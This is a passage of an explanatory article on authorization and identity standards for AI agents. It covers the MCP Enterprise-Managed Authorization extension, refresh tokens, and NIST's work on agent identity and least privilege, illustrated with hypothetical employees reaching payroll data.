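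The July revision mostly tightened other rules. The Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists new checks on which authorization server sent a response, and a rule that clients must not reuse one authorization server's credentials with another. In *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, written for the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, Tabata (2026) says the changes apply established practices rather than new concepts. Tabata expects refresh tokens, which let a program get new access tokens without another sign-in, to become more important for agents that keep working after the user has left. Refresh tokens would allow Priya's Friday check to run, but they also let access continue when nobody is watching.

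Enterprise-Managed Authorization, an optional extension to the Model Context Protocol (MCP), comes closer to limiting an assistant to the requester's permissions. The MCP project announced in June 2026 that the extension was stable. It lets a company's identity provider, the service employees sign in to, decide which MCP servers each person may reach. The provider checks the person's groups and roles. If the person qualifies, the provider signs a statement that this user may reach this server through this client, and the client exchanges the statement for an access token.

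According to the Model Context Protocol's *Identity assertion*, a guide for developers, the statement is valid for a few minutes and can be used once. The server can then identify the employee making the request, which a shared account would hide. But the provider controls only whether Omar can reach the payroll server. If he can reach it to see his own salary, the server still has to block him from seeing everyone else's.

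The extension also carries over existing mistakes in group membership. Because it automatically connects people to the servers their groups allow, Omar's leftover membership in a human resources group could link his assistant to that department's tools the first time he signed in. But the company can correct the mistake in one place. The Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* documentation says that revoking access takes effect immediately, which seems slightly too strong. In the developer guide's example, an access token lasts five minutes, so Omar could keep using one he already had until it expired, unless the server canceled it.

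Anthropic, Microsoft and Okta are adopting the extension. In the announcement, Aaron Parecki, Okta's director of identity standards, said it gives security teams "strict compliance control". Okta has a commercial interest in the extension because it sells identity services and is the first supported identity provider. The extension does give security teams more control than letting each employee connect tools individually, but whether it controls access to individual records depends on each server.

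### NIST's work on agent identity

NIST doesn't sell identity software, so it is more independent than the companies adopting the extension, but it hasn't yet published rules for agents. In a February 2026 concept paper, NIST requested comments by April 2 on a possible project to demonstrate how existing identity standards apply to AI agents. Besides the question about aggregated data, Booth and colleagues asked how a company can establish least privilege for an agent whose actions it can't fully predict, and how agents should handle authority delegated "on behalf of" someone.

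The project proposed in the concept paper would exclude assistants that answer from the files they search (retrieval-augmented generation) and systems that rely only on a model and its training data. Omar's question about the forgotten spreadsheet would probably be out of scope, as would a model fine-tuned on pay policies. An agent that looked up a salary in the payroll system and then acted on it would be in scope.

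The paper attracted more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's (2026) conference session description, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. Galluzzo co-wrote both the paper and the NIST post, which draws on the comments. The post says that agents need their own identifiers, credentials and entitlements, tied to whoever operates them. It recommends short-lived, narrow credentials and advises against giving agents an employee's credentials.

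This is close to U ∩ A, because it keeps the agent's identity separate and connects it to a person. But NIST hasn't said that an agent may never exceed the requester's permissions, and its wording could also cover agents that work for a system instead of a person.

NIST's cybersecurity center, the NCCoE, has since released a summary of the comments. Its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, invites further feedback on a rolling basis. The page now uses "SI", for "super intelligence", where the concept paper said "AI". The center plans to produce a practice guide with example systems built from commercial products. Companies could copy those examples but wouldn't have to.
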